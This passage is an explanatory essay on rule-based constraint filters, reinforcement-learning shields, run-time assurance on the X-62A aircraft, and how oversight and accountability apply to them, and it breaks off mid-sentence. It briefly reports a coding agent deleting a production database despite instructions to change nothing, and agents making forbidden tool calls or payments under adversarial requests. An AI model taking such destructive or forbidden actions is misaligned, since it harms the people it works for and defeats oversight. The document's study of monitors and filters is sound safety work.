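# Hand-coded constraint filters and accountable oversight of learned agents

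## What a constraint filter is, and what accountable oversight asks of it

A constraint filter is a layer of rules that checks each action a learned system proposes. The action takes effect only in a form the rules allow. Engineers use these filters on robots, aircraft, trading programs and, more recently, assistants built on language models.

Suppose an assistant handles refunds for a shop. A customer complains, and the assistant looks up the order and proposes to pay back $750. Before any money leaves, a short piece of code outside the assistant compares that amount with a cap of $500 and blocks the payment. The code checks only the amount, not whether the refund is fair or what motivated it, so a cap works the same way against a mistake and a theft. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts what seems to have been a mistake, in which an agent named Lobstar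 Wilde sent a stranger crypto tokens worth about $450,000, by its operator's estimate, when the stranger had asked for about $320.

An example like this leaves open whether such rules constrain the system behind them, including in cases nobody thought of. It also leaves open whether outsiders can find out what happened when the rules fail and hold someone accountable for it.

### The parts of a filter

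Baracaldo (2026) notes in *From Alignment to Access Control* that security staff use the word "policy" for access rules, application developers use it for limits on an agent's workflow, and reinforcement-learning researchers use it for the trained model itself. A *learned policy*, in the researchers' sense, is a mapping from situations to actions that is produced by training rather than written by a programmer. It may steer a drone, or it may be a language model that acts through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to run a function such as sending an email or a payment. The *specification* is the written statement of what must never happen. Engineers code the filter from the specification or have a program compute it.

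The filter expresses the specification as *predicates*, tests with a yes-or-no answer. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide from Amazon Web Services to the language its customers use to write such rules, gives an example in which only the user John may process refunds, and only for "$500 or less". The rule tests the username and the amount. An *intervention* occurs each time a filter blocks or changes a proposed action. A *false block* is an intervention against a permitted action, and a *missed violation* is a forbidden action that the filter lets through.

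The AWS rule produces a false block. Its specification permits a refund of exactly $500, but the code tests whether the amount is below 500, so John cannot pay it. Ten refunds of $499 to the same customer are not a missed violation, because they satisfy both the code and the specification. False blocks and missed violations are both defined relative to the specification, so a filter can be free of both and still allow things its owner would hate.

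A better specification would cap the running total. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) describes an email-and-payments assistant with three rules: never email personal information to anyone not on the approved list, never send one recipient more than a fixed sum in a day, and send nothing after the user revokes access. To enforce the daily cap, the filter keeps a running total, spent(*k*, *w*), of payments to each recipient *k* on each day *w*. It allows a new payment *v* only if spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the cap.

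All three rules are *safety properties*, requirements that some bad event never occurs. Formally, Ray treats a requirement *P* as a set of infinite sequences of actions. *P* is a safety property if every sequence outside *P* has a finite initial part whose every continuation is also outside *P*. Every breach therefore happens at an identifiable moment. The requirement that a confirmation eventually follow each payment is not a safety property, because the confirmation might always still arrive. Ray proves that a gate that must decide before an irreversible action, without delaying compliant ones, can enforce only safety properties.

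The three rules differ in how they can be checked. A program can look up an amount or a revocation, but deciding whether an email contains personal information requires a judge that can make mistakes. Ray describes the judge by two rates, the probability that it flags a compliant action and the probability that it passes a violating one. Once a given judge's threshold is set as well as it can be, lowering one rate raises the other, however carefully the code around the judge is written.

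A payment is also unusually easy to refuse, because nothing has to happen in its place. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so a filter that rejects a command must supply another. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for physical systems: a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback that supplies a safe action, and a mechanism for intervening. A fallback is called a *backup controller* when it is a simple controller that engineers have verified in advance.

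### Prompts, training constraints and learned classifiers

The easiest way to impose a rule on a language model is to write it into the prompt, the text the model receives along with its task. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. She blames it for a case in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Enforcement depends on the same model that the rule is meant to limit, and nothing outside the model blocks a forbidden call.

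Putting the rules in an agent's prompt does reduce violations. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to draw it into violations. Without the rules, it carried out forbidden tool calls in over 98 percent of those episodes. With the rules in its prompt, the share fell to between 13 and 15 percent, though the agent also refused about 9 percent of legitimate requests. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a smaller drop, from 95.3 to 40.7 percent of risky cases, when the prompt held the organisation's rules but not the facts needed to apply them. The effect can also be unstable. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), one small model went from 84 violations in 1,536 episodes to 813 once a single correct precedent was present. A mitigation tested in the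 same work restored full compliance, but anyone relying on the prompt would have to know about the weakness to apply it.

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, distinguish whether the model chooses the safe action from whether anything would stop it if it did not. A single success rate would combine the two. In one scenario, the agent should escalate a refund above $500 to a human. Some models do and some do not, but a layer outside the model rejects the refund either way. The company behind the study sells such a layer and tested a simulation of it, so the finding that no forbidden call got through is better evidence about the design than about the product in use.

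A constraint applied during training shapes the learned policy itself. The developer either penalises violations or gives safety its own signal, separate from the reward. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys both approaches. Penalties yield an agent that minimises the risk of a violation after training, and constrained optimisation balances safety against performance, with no guarantee of safety while the agent is learning. The resulting policy only tends to be safe, whereas a shield, the reinforcement-learning version of a filter, can guarantee safety while it is switched on, provided its model of the environment captures everything relevant to safety.

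Learned classifiers are the easiest to mistake for filters because they also check actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes one that reviews each of a coding agent's tool calls for destructive actions, such as mass deletion of files. It can block a call as a filter can, but its judgement comes from training, and nobody can read off in advance what it will block. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter that cites Anthropic's own benchmarks, the system wrongly flags 0.4 percent of real traffic and misses 17 percent of real cases in which the agent overstepped. Shang and colleagues trained a guard of this type that let violations through in about 8 percent of hostile episodes, clearly better than the prompt alone. However, their test set contained only cases on which a coded checker had reached a definite verdict, and they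 grant that complete coded checks can still be used directly for rules of that sort. The classifier is useful where nobody has written the check, or where the check needs facts that are not available before the action.

In practice the categories mix. Ray's rule about personal information is a filter with a classifier inside it. The code always enforces the classifier's verdict, which may be wrong.

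### The case for filters, and where it weakens

The usual arguments for filters each have some merit, but less than they first appear to have. Supporters say that humans write the rules and other humans can read them, that testers can check the rules without touching the learned policy, and that the rules stay the same when the developer retrains the policy.

People no longer write every filter by hand. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) advertises that teams can state a rule in ordinary English and have it converted automatically into Cedar, the company's rule language. Similarly, a program computes shields from a specification and a model of the environment. In both cases, a person still writes the specification, and somebody then has to check that the filter matches it.

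Readability makes that check possible. Anyone who compares the AWS refund rule with its two-line specification can find the $500 slip in a minute, whereas no one could find an equivalent error in a classifier's weights. Still, the vendor's own teaching example contains the slip. Rules also become harder to read as they accumulate. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by AI agents, runs eight checks under each rule set and approves a payment if any one rule set passes it. A strict limit in one set may therefore have no effect because another set has a laxer one. Even a rule set that works as written can allow unwelcome payments. The filter in *NOMOS* (2026) refused every call it received that was directed at an attacker's account, but it allowed attacker-induced payments to payees already in the transaction history because the written policy permitted those payees.

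Some rules cannot be written in this form at all. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes company procedures that depend on whether the customer has confirmed something earlier in the conversation, which cannot be determined from any single argument of the tool call. The paper's learned verifier, which reads the dialogue, caught more violations with fewer blocks than guards that check only the arguments.

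Separate testing works well for a payment cap. A tester can submit a $750 refund, expect a denial, and get the same answer whichever model made the request. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed thousands of human-written attacks on 14 models in a simulated bank. Some money reached forbidden recipients when the models acted alone, but none did when a coded check on recipients and limits screened their payments. Uchibeke's company makes the check, and he says the result depends on the rule being configured correctly.

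Such a test cannot establish how the whole system behaves once the filter starts to intervene. Ray points out that blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, so error rates measured on a fixed list of actions need not carry over to a live run. In robotics, a filtered command may take a robot into states that none of its training demonstrations contained, where, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains, its learned policy becomes unreliable and the task fails. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studied a filter on a learned policy that keeps small drones apart. The filter looked one step ahead, but the policy had learned manoeuvres several steps long. At an aggressive setting, the interventions broke up those manoeuvres until the rate of near mid-air collisions climbed back toward the baseline.

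Retraining raises a related difficulty because it changes how much the system relies on the rules, even when their text stays the same. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) makes the best case for independence, arguing that developers can pursue safety and task performance separately and still end up with an optimal policy. However, its method trains the policy with the filter on and then runs it behind the same filter. Earlier studies that it cites found that a policy unaware of its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns of the opposite failure, in which an agent trained behind a filter may depend on it and perform badly if someone removes or replaces it.

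These doubts matter much less for a payment cap than for a machine in motion. If the assistant responds to a refusal by trying something else, the cap still applies to the next attempt. The assistant becomes less useful, whereas the drones became less safe.

### Oversight and accountability

Even if the cap holds perfectly, it constrains the assistant without providing oversight. *Oversight* is an arrangement in which identified people can learn what a system does and correct it, and a filter can run for years with no one in that role. The shop might never learn, for example, that its rule turns away everyone owed exactly $500.

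*Accountability* requires more, and the most useful definition comes from outside computing. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted to establish whether those who exercise power in the European Union answer to anybody, so he needed a test that an institution could fail. His test has seven elements. An actor must have a relationship with a forum and be obliged to explain and justify its conduct to it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. Consequences range from fines to public embarrassment, and Bovens requires only that they be possible.

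On this definition a filter cannot be accountable, because the actor has to be a person or an organisation. Installing a filter does not make its owner accountable either. Bovens separates accountability from control in general, which includes orders, incentives and laws that direct behaviour in advance, and concludes that "not all forms of control are accountability mechanisms". A filter is a form of advance control, while accountability mostly comes afterwards, when somebody has to explain why the rule was written as it was.

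Logging is not enough for accountability either. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability but not as sufficient, because published information need not come before any particular forum. A company could record every refund its filter blocked and keep the file for ten years without anyone having both the right to ask about it and the power to do anything. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "accountability" more loosely, to mean an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied and to assign responsibility. It defines *auditability*, which it divides into five dimensions, as the property of leaving enough trustworthy evidence to do so. This account covers the evidence but leaves out the forum and the consequences, so an organisation could fully meet its definition of accountability without ever having to explain itself to anyone outside.

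Filters also raise what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One person writes the specification, another codes or generates the rule, a manager approves it, a vendor supplies the engine, and a different company trained the model. When a bad payment goes out, each can blame the next. Forums often hold the whole organisation to account, which saves them from having to identify the individuals responsible. Bovens finds it morally more adequate to judge each person by their own contribution, but for a filter that requires a record of who changed which rule, when, and who approved the change.

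### Four questions to ask of any filter

The same four questions apply to a refund cap, a flight limit and a trading control.

1. What does the filter guarantee, and on what assumptions? The AWS rule keeps any single refund below $500, if every refund passes through the gateway where the rule runs and the amount in the tool call is the amount that the payment system then sends.

2. What does it record? A list of completed refunds contains no trace of false blocks. To find those, a reviewer needs the proposals as well as the outcomes, and the version of the rule in force at the time.

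3. Who may change the rules? A cap that the assistant's own operator can raise in a hurry offers a different protection from one that needs a second signature. *AESP* requires human authorisation, up to biometric confirmation, for any change that widens an agent's permissions. The general name for such a procedure is *change control*: it fixes who may alter a filter, after which tests and approvals, and what record remains.

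4. Who answers when it fails, to whom, and with what possible consequences? The refund rule does contain a person's name, but John is only the user whom it allows to issue refunds. Nothing in it identifies who chose the limit, or who would have to explain it to a customer, a court or a regulator.

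## Shields in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning can say most exactly what a filter guarantees, because they prove theorems about their shields. A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds it adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Along the way it tries bad actions, which are harmless in a video game but can damage a drone, so researchers want a shield to work during training as well as afterwards.

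Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, set out the construction that later papers treat as the classical one.

### From specification to shield

People write a specification and a model of the environment. The specification is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic, such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step"). The formula has to express a safety property. A program can then turn it into an automaton, which uses a set of states to track what has happened so far and enters an error state when the specification is breached.

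The model is an *abstraction*, a rough account of which observations can follow which actions. It needs no probabilities, and it can be small even when the real environment has infinitely many states. But it must allow every sequence of events that can happen in reality, even if it also allows some that can't.

A program computes the rest, starting by combining the two automata into a game between the system, which picks actions, and the environment, which picks any observation that the abstraction allows. The system loses if the specification's automaton reaches its error state. To solve the game, the program starts from the losing states and works backwards, adding every state from which the environment can force a loss. When there are no more states to add, the states left out form the *winning region*, *W*, where the system can stay forever.

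In game state *g*, after observation *l*, the shield permits action *a* only if the next state δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) is in *W*.

A shield checks whether an action would make a later violation unavoidable, as well as whether it breaks a rule now. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake while it still has room to stop, so a filter that tests only whether the car has gone over the edge is useless. Enforcing a refund cap doesn't require looking ahead, because the code can refuse any payment at the last moment.

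### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second and, while the inlet valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in any new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, and the learner must find a way to operate the valve that uses little energy.

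The specification has four parts. The first two are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The third is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), which means that whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. The fourth is the same rule with open and close swapped.

The resulting game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

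Both numbers can be checked by hand. If the valve opens at 93 litres, it cannot close for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may enter and possibly none will leave. The level can then reach 99, which the specification allows. If the valve opens at 94, the level could reach 100, which the specification forbids. If the valve closes at 4 litres, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may reopen, which leaves 1. Once the valve reopens, the inflow is at least as large as the outflow, so the level stops falling.

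The numbers 93 and 4 don't appear in anything a person wrote. For a tank, a reviewer can derive them with a little arithmetic, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that shields for more complicated specifications behave in much more complicated ways. The common argument that filters are readable therefore applies more to the specification and the abstraction than to the shield itself.

Some of the shield's interventions will be unnecessary. When it refuses to open the valve at 94 litres, for example, water may well be leaving the tank. However, the paper proves that the shield interferes no more than it must: for every action it blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which allowing that action would carry a real chance of a later breach. Reducing the number of interventions therefore requires a more precise abstraction.

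### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Engineers can place a shield before or after the learner. A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the learner's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, compares preemptive and post-posed shields on practical grounds. Some popular learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A preemptive shield is easy to add to these versions, and it leaves the final decision with the learner. Adding one to other algorithms can be hard. A post-posed shield works with almost any learner or policy, including a finished policy that won't be retrained, and the policy needs no information about the shield. Its corrections can be crude, so Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner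 rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

The choice of shield also affects what a reviewer can find out later. With a post-posed shield, an operator can log both the proposed action and the executed one at every step. A preemptive shield leaves no rejected proposals to log, because the learner can pick only from the list of safe actions. The operator could still log that list, but it would not show what the policy would have done without the shield.

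### Experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in simulation. A robot in a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In a 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid an opponent circling the middle. A car had to drive around a block without touching the walls. A submarine in the Atari game *Seaquest* had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and could surface without a diver only when oxygen was low. The last test used the water tank. They reported computing times of two seconds or less for every shield.

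No shielded learner broke its specification, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded learners also tended to learn faster in the grid, car and tank experiments, but in *Seaquest* the shield did not affect the score.

These results are weaker evidence about deployment than about the theorem, because the shields had better information than a deployed system would. In the grids, the researchers supplied an exact abstraction. In *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen image, while the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator's internal state. A real submarine would have to estimate its depth and oxygen from sensors.

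In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared methods that offer hard guarantees during both training and use. They screened 620 papers and found 47 that present such methods, only a handful of which involved physical experiments. They then ran their own tests on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five versions of common learning algorithms, with ten random seeds each.

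They compared three ways of keeping actions safe. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, drawn at random or supplied by a backup controller. *Projection* swaps it for the nearest safe action. *Masking* restricts the learner to safe actions from the start, like a preemptive shield. All three kept every run safe, whereas the unshielded algorithms still committed some violations after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and relied least on the safety mechanism, although it is the simplest of the three to build.

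### How learning responds to the filter

When a filter overrides an action, the learning update can credit the reward to the action the agent proposed or to the action the filter executed instead. The update can also include a penalty for proposing an unsafe action.

Advice conflicts on which action to credit when the filter changes the learner's choice. The 2025 review recommends crediting the executed action, so that the learner does not associate a reward with an action it never took. Krasowski and colleagues found that this helped only with projection and made replacement worse. It clearly harmed PPO, a widely used algorithm that is designed to learn from its own current choices. In one set of pendulum tests, the filter still altered an average of 28 percent of steps after training when PPO with projection had learned from the executed actions, compared with zero when it had learned with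 penalties.

In those experiments, penalties gave the highest reward and the lowest rate of intervention for both replacement and projection, and the penalised learners even outperformed the average unshielded one. But Alshiekh and colleagues saw the opposite in their 15-by-9 grid. The only learner to find the best route submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrections, while the penalised ones learned worse routes. A penalty probably helps when good performance lies well inside the limits, as with an upright pendulum, and hurts when the best route runs right beside the danger.

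A filter can also push the learner towards the edge of the safe set. Projection moves every unsafe proposed action to that edge, so the learner gathers a disproportionate amount of experience there. A policy that ends up operating at the edge meets its specification but leaves the least room for errors in the model. Replacing unsafe actions with a backup controller's action similarly over-represents that action in the learner's experience. Replacing them with randomly chosen safe ones spreads the extra experience evenly across them, which encourages exploration but makes it harder for the learner to exploit what it already does well.

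Shields can also slow learning. According to the review, visits to unsafe states may help a learner understand its task, so a restrictive shield can keep it from finding the best policy.

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, whether or not the learner is penalized for unsafe proposals. Penalties discourage these proposals but do not ensure that none survive in the final policy. Without penalties, the learner has no reason to drop them, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions, and they can even be part of its optimal policy. This argument is based on how the method works, and the paper's experiments do not test a trained policy without its shield.

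Intervention rates after training give some indirect evidence of how much a policy depends on the filter. If the filter almost never changes the policy's proposed actions, the policy would probably behave much the same without it, at least in the situations tested. The pendulum controller that needed correcting in 28 percent of its steps plainly depended on the filter. An operator who logs interventions can measure this rate on a working system, and should measure it again after every retraining.

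### Shields that accept some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could make a constraint violation unavoidable, however unlikely that outcome is. In many settings, this blocks almost every action. For example, a delivery drone cannot rule out that another aircraft will fly erratically.

A *probabilistic shield* uses a probabilistic model to compute, for each action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next *h* steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if that probability is at most a threshold ε. A finite horizon *h*, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery, is usually necessary because a small risk that recurs forever will eventually lead to an unsafe state.

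In the review's demonstration, a simulated drone delivers a package among buildings, and in each cell the wind has a 5 percent chance of pushing it off course. The researchers set *h* to 20 steps and tried risk thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 percent. The drone crashed less during training when the threshold was lower. With no shield, it learned the shortest and narrowest route. With a threshold of zero, it took a long detour around the buildings. At 3 and 5 percent, it still flew between them but kept slightly further away, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a threshold of zero.

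A shield that checks each action separately can let an agent exceed the risk limit, because it assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to three hazards in a row, each with a 10 percent chance of disaster. The agent can avoid the first two but not the third. If the limit is 20 percent, the shield lets the agent accept the first hazard, because the lowest achievable risk is then 19 percent. If the agent survives, the same calculation applies to the second hazard, and the shield permits that too. A policy that accepts both runs a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. The review acknowledges this problem but accepts it because the shield is easy to compute and does not penalize an agent for risks that it has already survived.

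Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between zero and one, there are environments in which no shield can always keep the total risk within the limit and also never interfere with a policy that was already within it. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero.

Their proof needs only five states, which can be pictured as two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one. A coin toss decides which room the agent enters, and the specification allows a 50 percent chance of death. A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is not. When the agent heads for the fatal exit in the left room, nothing in the run so far shows what it would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the exit, it interferes with a policy that may have been acceptable. If it permits the exit, it must block the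 fatal exit in the right room, which interferes with a different acceptable policy.

Designers therefore have to give something up. Heck and colleagues keep the guarantee and build shields that allow as much as possible without breaking it. These shields have to use the run's history, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on the risks already taken. Heck and colleagues compared their shields with the classical shield and with a *δ-shield*, an earlier design that blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than a set amount. The table gives three of their results for a greedy agent that pursues reward and ignores safety. Each cell shows the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

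| Task and risk limit | No shield | Classical shield | δ-shield | History-based shield, built during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%; 2.0% allowed | 0%; 2.0% allowed | 10.0%; 20.4% allowed |
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% allowed | 47.9%; 100% allowed | 1.0%; 79.0% allowed |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% allowed | 24.0%; 100% allowed | 16.0%; 53.8% allowed |

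In these rows the δ-shield either did nothing or was as strict as the classical one. The history-based shield stayed within every limit and allowed more than the classical shield, though the gain in power management was small. However, it answered fewer queries per second and needed hundreds of megabytes of extra memory on some tasks. The researchers tested all of these shields on small simulated models that they knew completely.

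### Any learner, but only one model

A δ-shield's guarantee does not hold for every learner, although advocates of shields often claim that a shield's guarantee does. On the power-management task with a 20 percent limit, the same shield let every action through, so the chance of failure depended entirely on the agent. It was 47.9 percent for the greedy agent, 13.1 percent for an agent acting at random and 6.3 percent for a deliberately timid agent.

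The classical shield's guarantee holds for any policy, including a badly trained or malicious one, because the proof makes no assumption about how the policy was produced. The same is true of the history-based shields of Heck and colleagues. Both proofs assume, however, that the model is right.

The water tank shows how a shield can fail when its abstraction is wrong. Suppose the tank springs a leak and loses 2 litres a second. The shield still allows the valve to close at 4 litres. The tank is then empty after two seconds, but the rule against wear keeps the valve shut for three. The failure occurs because the abstraction did not include a leak, even though the program solved its game correctly and the shield did what the program computed.

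If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the construction counts the game as won for the system, because a shield only has to work in environments that match its model. In the tank example, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all positions reached this way into a single "paradise state", from which the system always wins. The shield permits any action that keeps the game won, so in this state it permits every action. Taken literally, this means the shield stops restricting the learner as soon as the evidence shows that its model is wrong.

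Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an event in deployment that the abstraction rules out proves the abstraction is incorrect, so the system could log the event, alert someone and hand over to a backup controller. The review suggests braking or landing when a system is outside the winning region. Krasowski and colleagues describe a separate monitor, added by Fulton and Platzer, that compares each observed change in the environment with what the model predicts. With several candidate models, Fulton and Platzer's guarantee holds as long as at least one model is correct throughout.

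Other errors are harder for a shield to detect. It can keep a vehicle out of every state labelled "collision", but according to the review, it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Engineers can test an abstraction against recordings of the real system, and some techniques guarantee that it covers all the recorded behaviour, but the abstraction would still omit a leak that never occurred during the recordings.

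The size of the model limits what a program can solve. Current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but realistic ones may be far larger. (Continuous motion, such as an aircraft's, needs other ways of computing safe sets.) To keep the model small, the review recommends dropping every feature that is irrelevant to safety, such as temperature for a drone. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which features are irrelevant, and they could be wrong about temperature if the drone's battery fades in the cold.

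Responsibility for a shield lies mostly in these decisions. Alshiekh and colleagues take the abstraction as given, which is acceptable in a proof. After an accident, however, an investigator would learn little from knowing that the shield had been proved correct. They would need the abstraction itself, the reasons for each omission and the names of the people who accepted them.

### Shields that change during use

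Changing a classical shield's specification requires computing a new shield, so a reviewer can at least identify when the rules changed. Some newer shields, however, are designed to change while the system runs.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) presents a shield for finished policies that can enforce safety properties and also require that something good eventually happens, for example that a robot keeps returning to a charging station. Ray's gate for irreversible actions cannot enforce requirements of this second kind. The shield enforces them by shifting the policy's action probabilities towards the goal, using a known map of which states lead to which. A parameter sets how strong this shift is. At a low setting, the robot mostly pursues its own reward, and at a high setting it visits the required places more often. In the demonstration, a user can change this parameter,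 place new walls and add new goals while the robot is moving.

That flexibility is useful when a motor fails or a battery runs low. But two runs with the same shield and written goals can differ because somebody moved a slider, so the log has to record the slider's setting.

The shields of Heck and colleagues can start out as strict as the classical shield and grow more permissive with experience. After each run, the program reviews the choices the agent proposed and permits each one if the enlarged shield would still keep the total risk within the limit. Updating the shield between runs preserves the guarantee on total risk, but updating it at every step within a run can break that guarantee, even though each intermediate shield is safe on its own.

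The shield also depends on the order of the updates, because permitting one risky choice uses up part of the allowance. A choice that the program considers early can therefore rule out a more useful one later. Two teams with the same specification and model could end up with different shields because their logs listed the same events in a different order. To reconstruct why such a shield blocked or allowed an action, an auditor would need the earlier proposals in their original order and the time of each update.

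## Flight limits on the X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to evaluate flight controls. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, which suited it to testing a learned policy on a real fighter. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in the Air Combat Evolution programme, which had begun with simulated dogfights. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four groups of developers loaded machine-learning agents into the aircraft in early December 2022, and the agents flew it over several days at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

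The school used an older system of "safety trips" for these agents instead of building a new filter. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Engineers first proved the system in the late 1990s. When the school upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models, it did not change the core of the safety trips.

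Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot in the programme, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they’re going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He also said that every test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. This rating comes from the people who ran the tests and is based on their confidence in the trips, not on a measured accident rate.

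### What the Air Force and DARPA have published

The official accounts don't give the number of automatic trips, which would show how much the agents depended on the filter. The Air Force statement *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. In 2023 the agents fought mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could disengage the AI independently, but according to Kohler they never had to activate the safety switch during the dogfights.

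This is good news, but it covers only the pilots' switch during the dogfights, not the automatic trips or the rest of the 21 flights. An agent could have set off several automatic trips and the statement would still be true. DARPA's account of the first flights is similarly limited. The programme manager says his team met no "major issues" but did find some differences from the simulations. He does not say what the differences were or whether any of them led to an intervention.

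Reports of later flights also focus on what the agents achieved. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes a flight at more than 550 miles per hour with Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, on board. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the agents used infrared sensor data to make 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. A human safety pilot still flies on every test, according to *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* (New Atlas).

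The filter has also begun to change. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force release carried by EIN Presswire, mentions April 2026 tests of "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. It gives no results and does not specify who the user is or who approves the limits.

In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying another aircraft, a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can switch between human and AI control. The announcement does not mention automatic trips, so it is unclear whether this aircraft has an equivalent of the X-62A's system or relies on the pilot.

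Outsiders cannot tell from the published accounts how often the filter acted, or which limits it was enforcing when it did. The Air Force may well hold complete records of this and review them carefully, and a commander who can question a test team and ground its aircraft is a forum in Bovens's sense.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers call this kind of arrangement *run-time assurance*. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2022) divides it into parts. The *primary controller* does the task and proposes an input, *u*<sub>des</sub>. A *monitor* checks for an approaching violation, while the backup controller computes an input that would keep the system safe. Decision logic selects the input that reaches the aircraft, *u*<sub>act</sub>. This logic should keep the aircraft within its limits and, as far as that allows, keep *u*<sub>act</sub> close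 to *u*<sub>des</sub>.

The primary controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person, because the monitor uses only the aircraft's state and the proposed input.

Designers also have to decide when the primary controller gets control back. An *unlatched* system returns it as soon as the danger has passed. Control can then switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out moving parts and is unpleasant for passengers. A *latched* system waits until a separate condition is met, such as a human having assessed the problem. The X-62A's safety trips are closer to latched, since each one leaves a person flying the aircraft.

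Hobbs and colleagues also describe a design that does not require verifying the backup controller in advance. The controller only generates recovery paths, and the monitor simulates each one and stores the latest that proves safe. If the controller later fails to find a new path, the aircraft follows the stored one. Even a neural network can therefore serve as the backup, although the safety guarantee depends entirely on the monitor and its simulation.

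### Why obeying a limit now is not enough

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The only rule is not to hit the wall, and the car has not yet broken it. But stopping in two feet would take a deceleration of about 167 g, and a car that can brake at 1 g needs more than 330 feet.

The *constraint set* contains every state that satisfies the rules at this moment. Engineers write each rule as a function φ<sub>*i*</sub> of the state *x*, and the constraint set contains the states for which every φ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) ≥ 0. For example, if two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, the function is the distance between them in metres minus 30.

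The *safe set* is a smaller set inside it, containing only states from which a controller can keep obeying the rules forever. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, approaching at speed *v* with maximum braking *a*, a state is safe if

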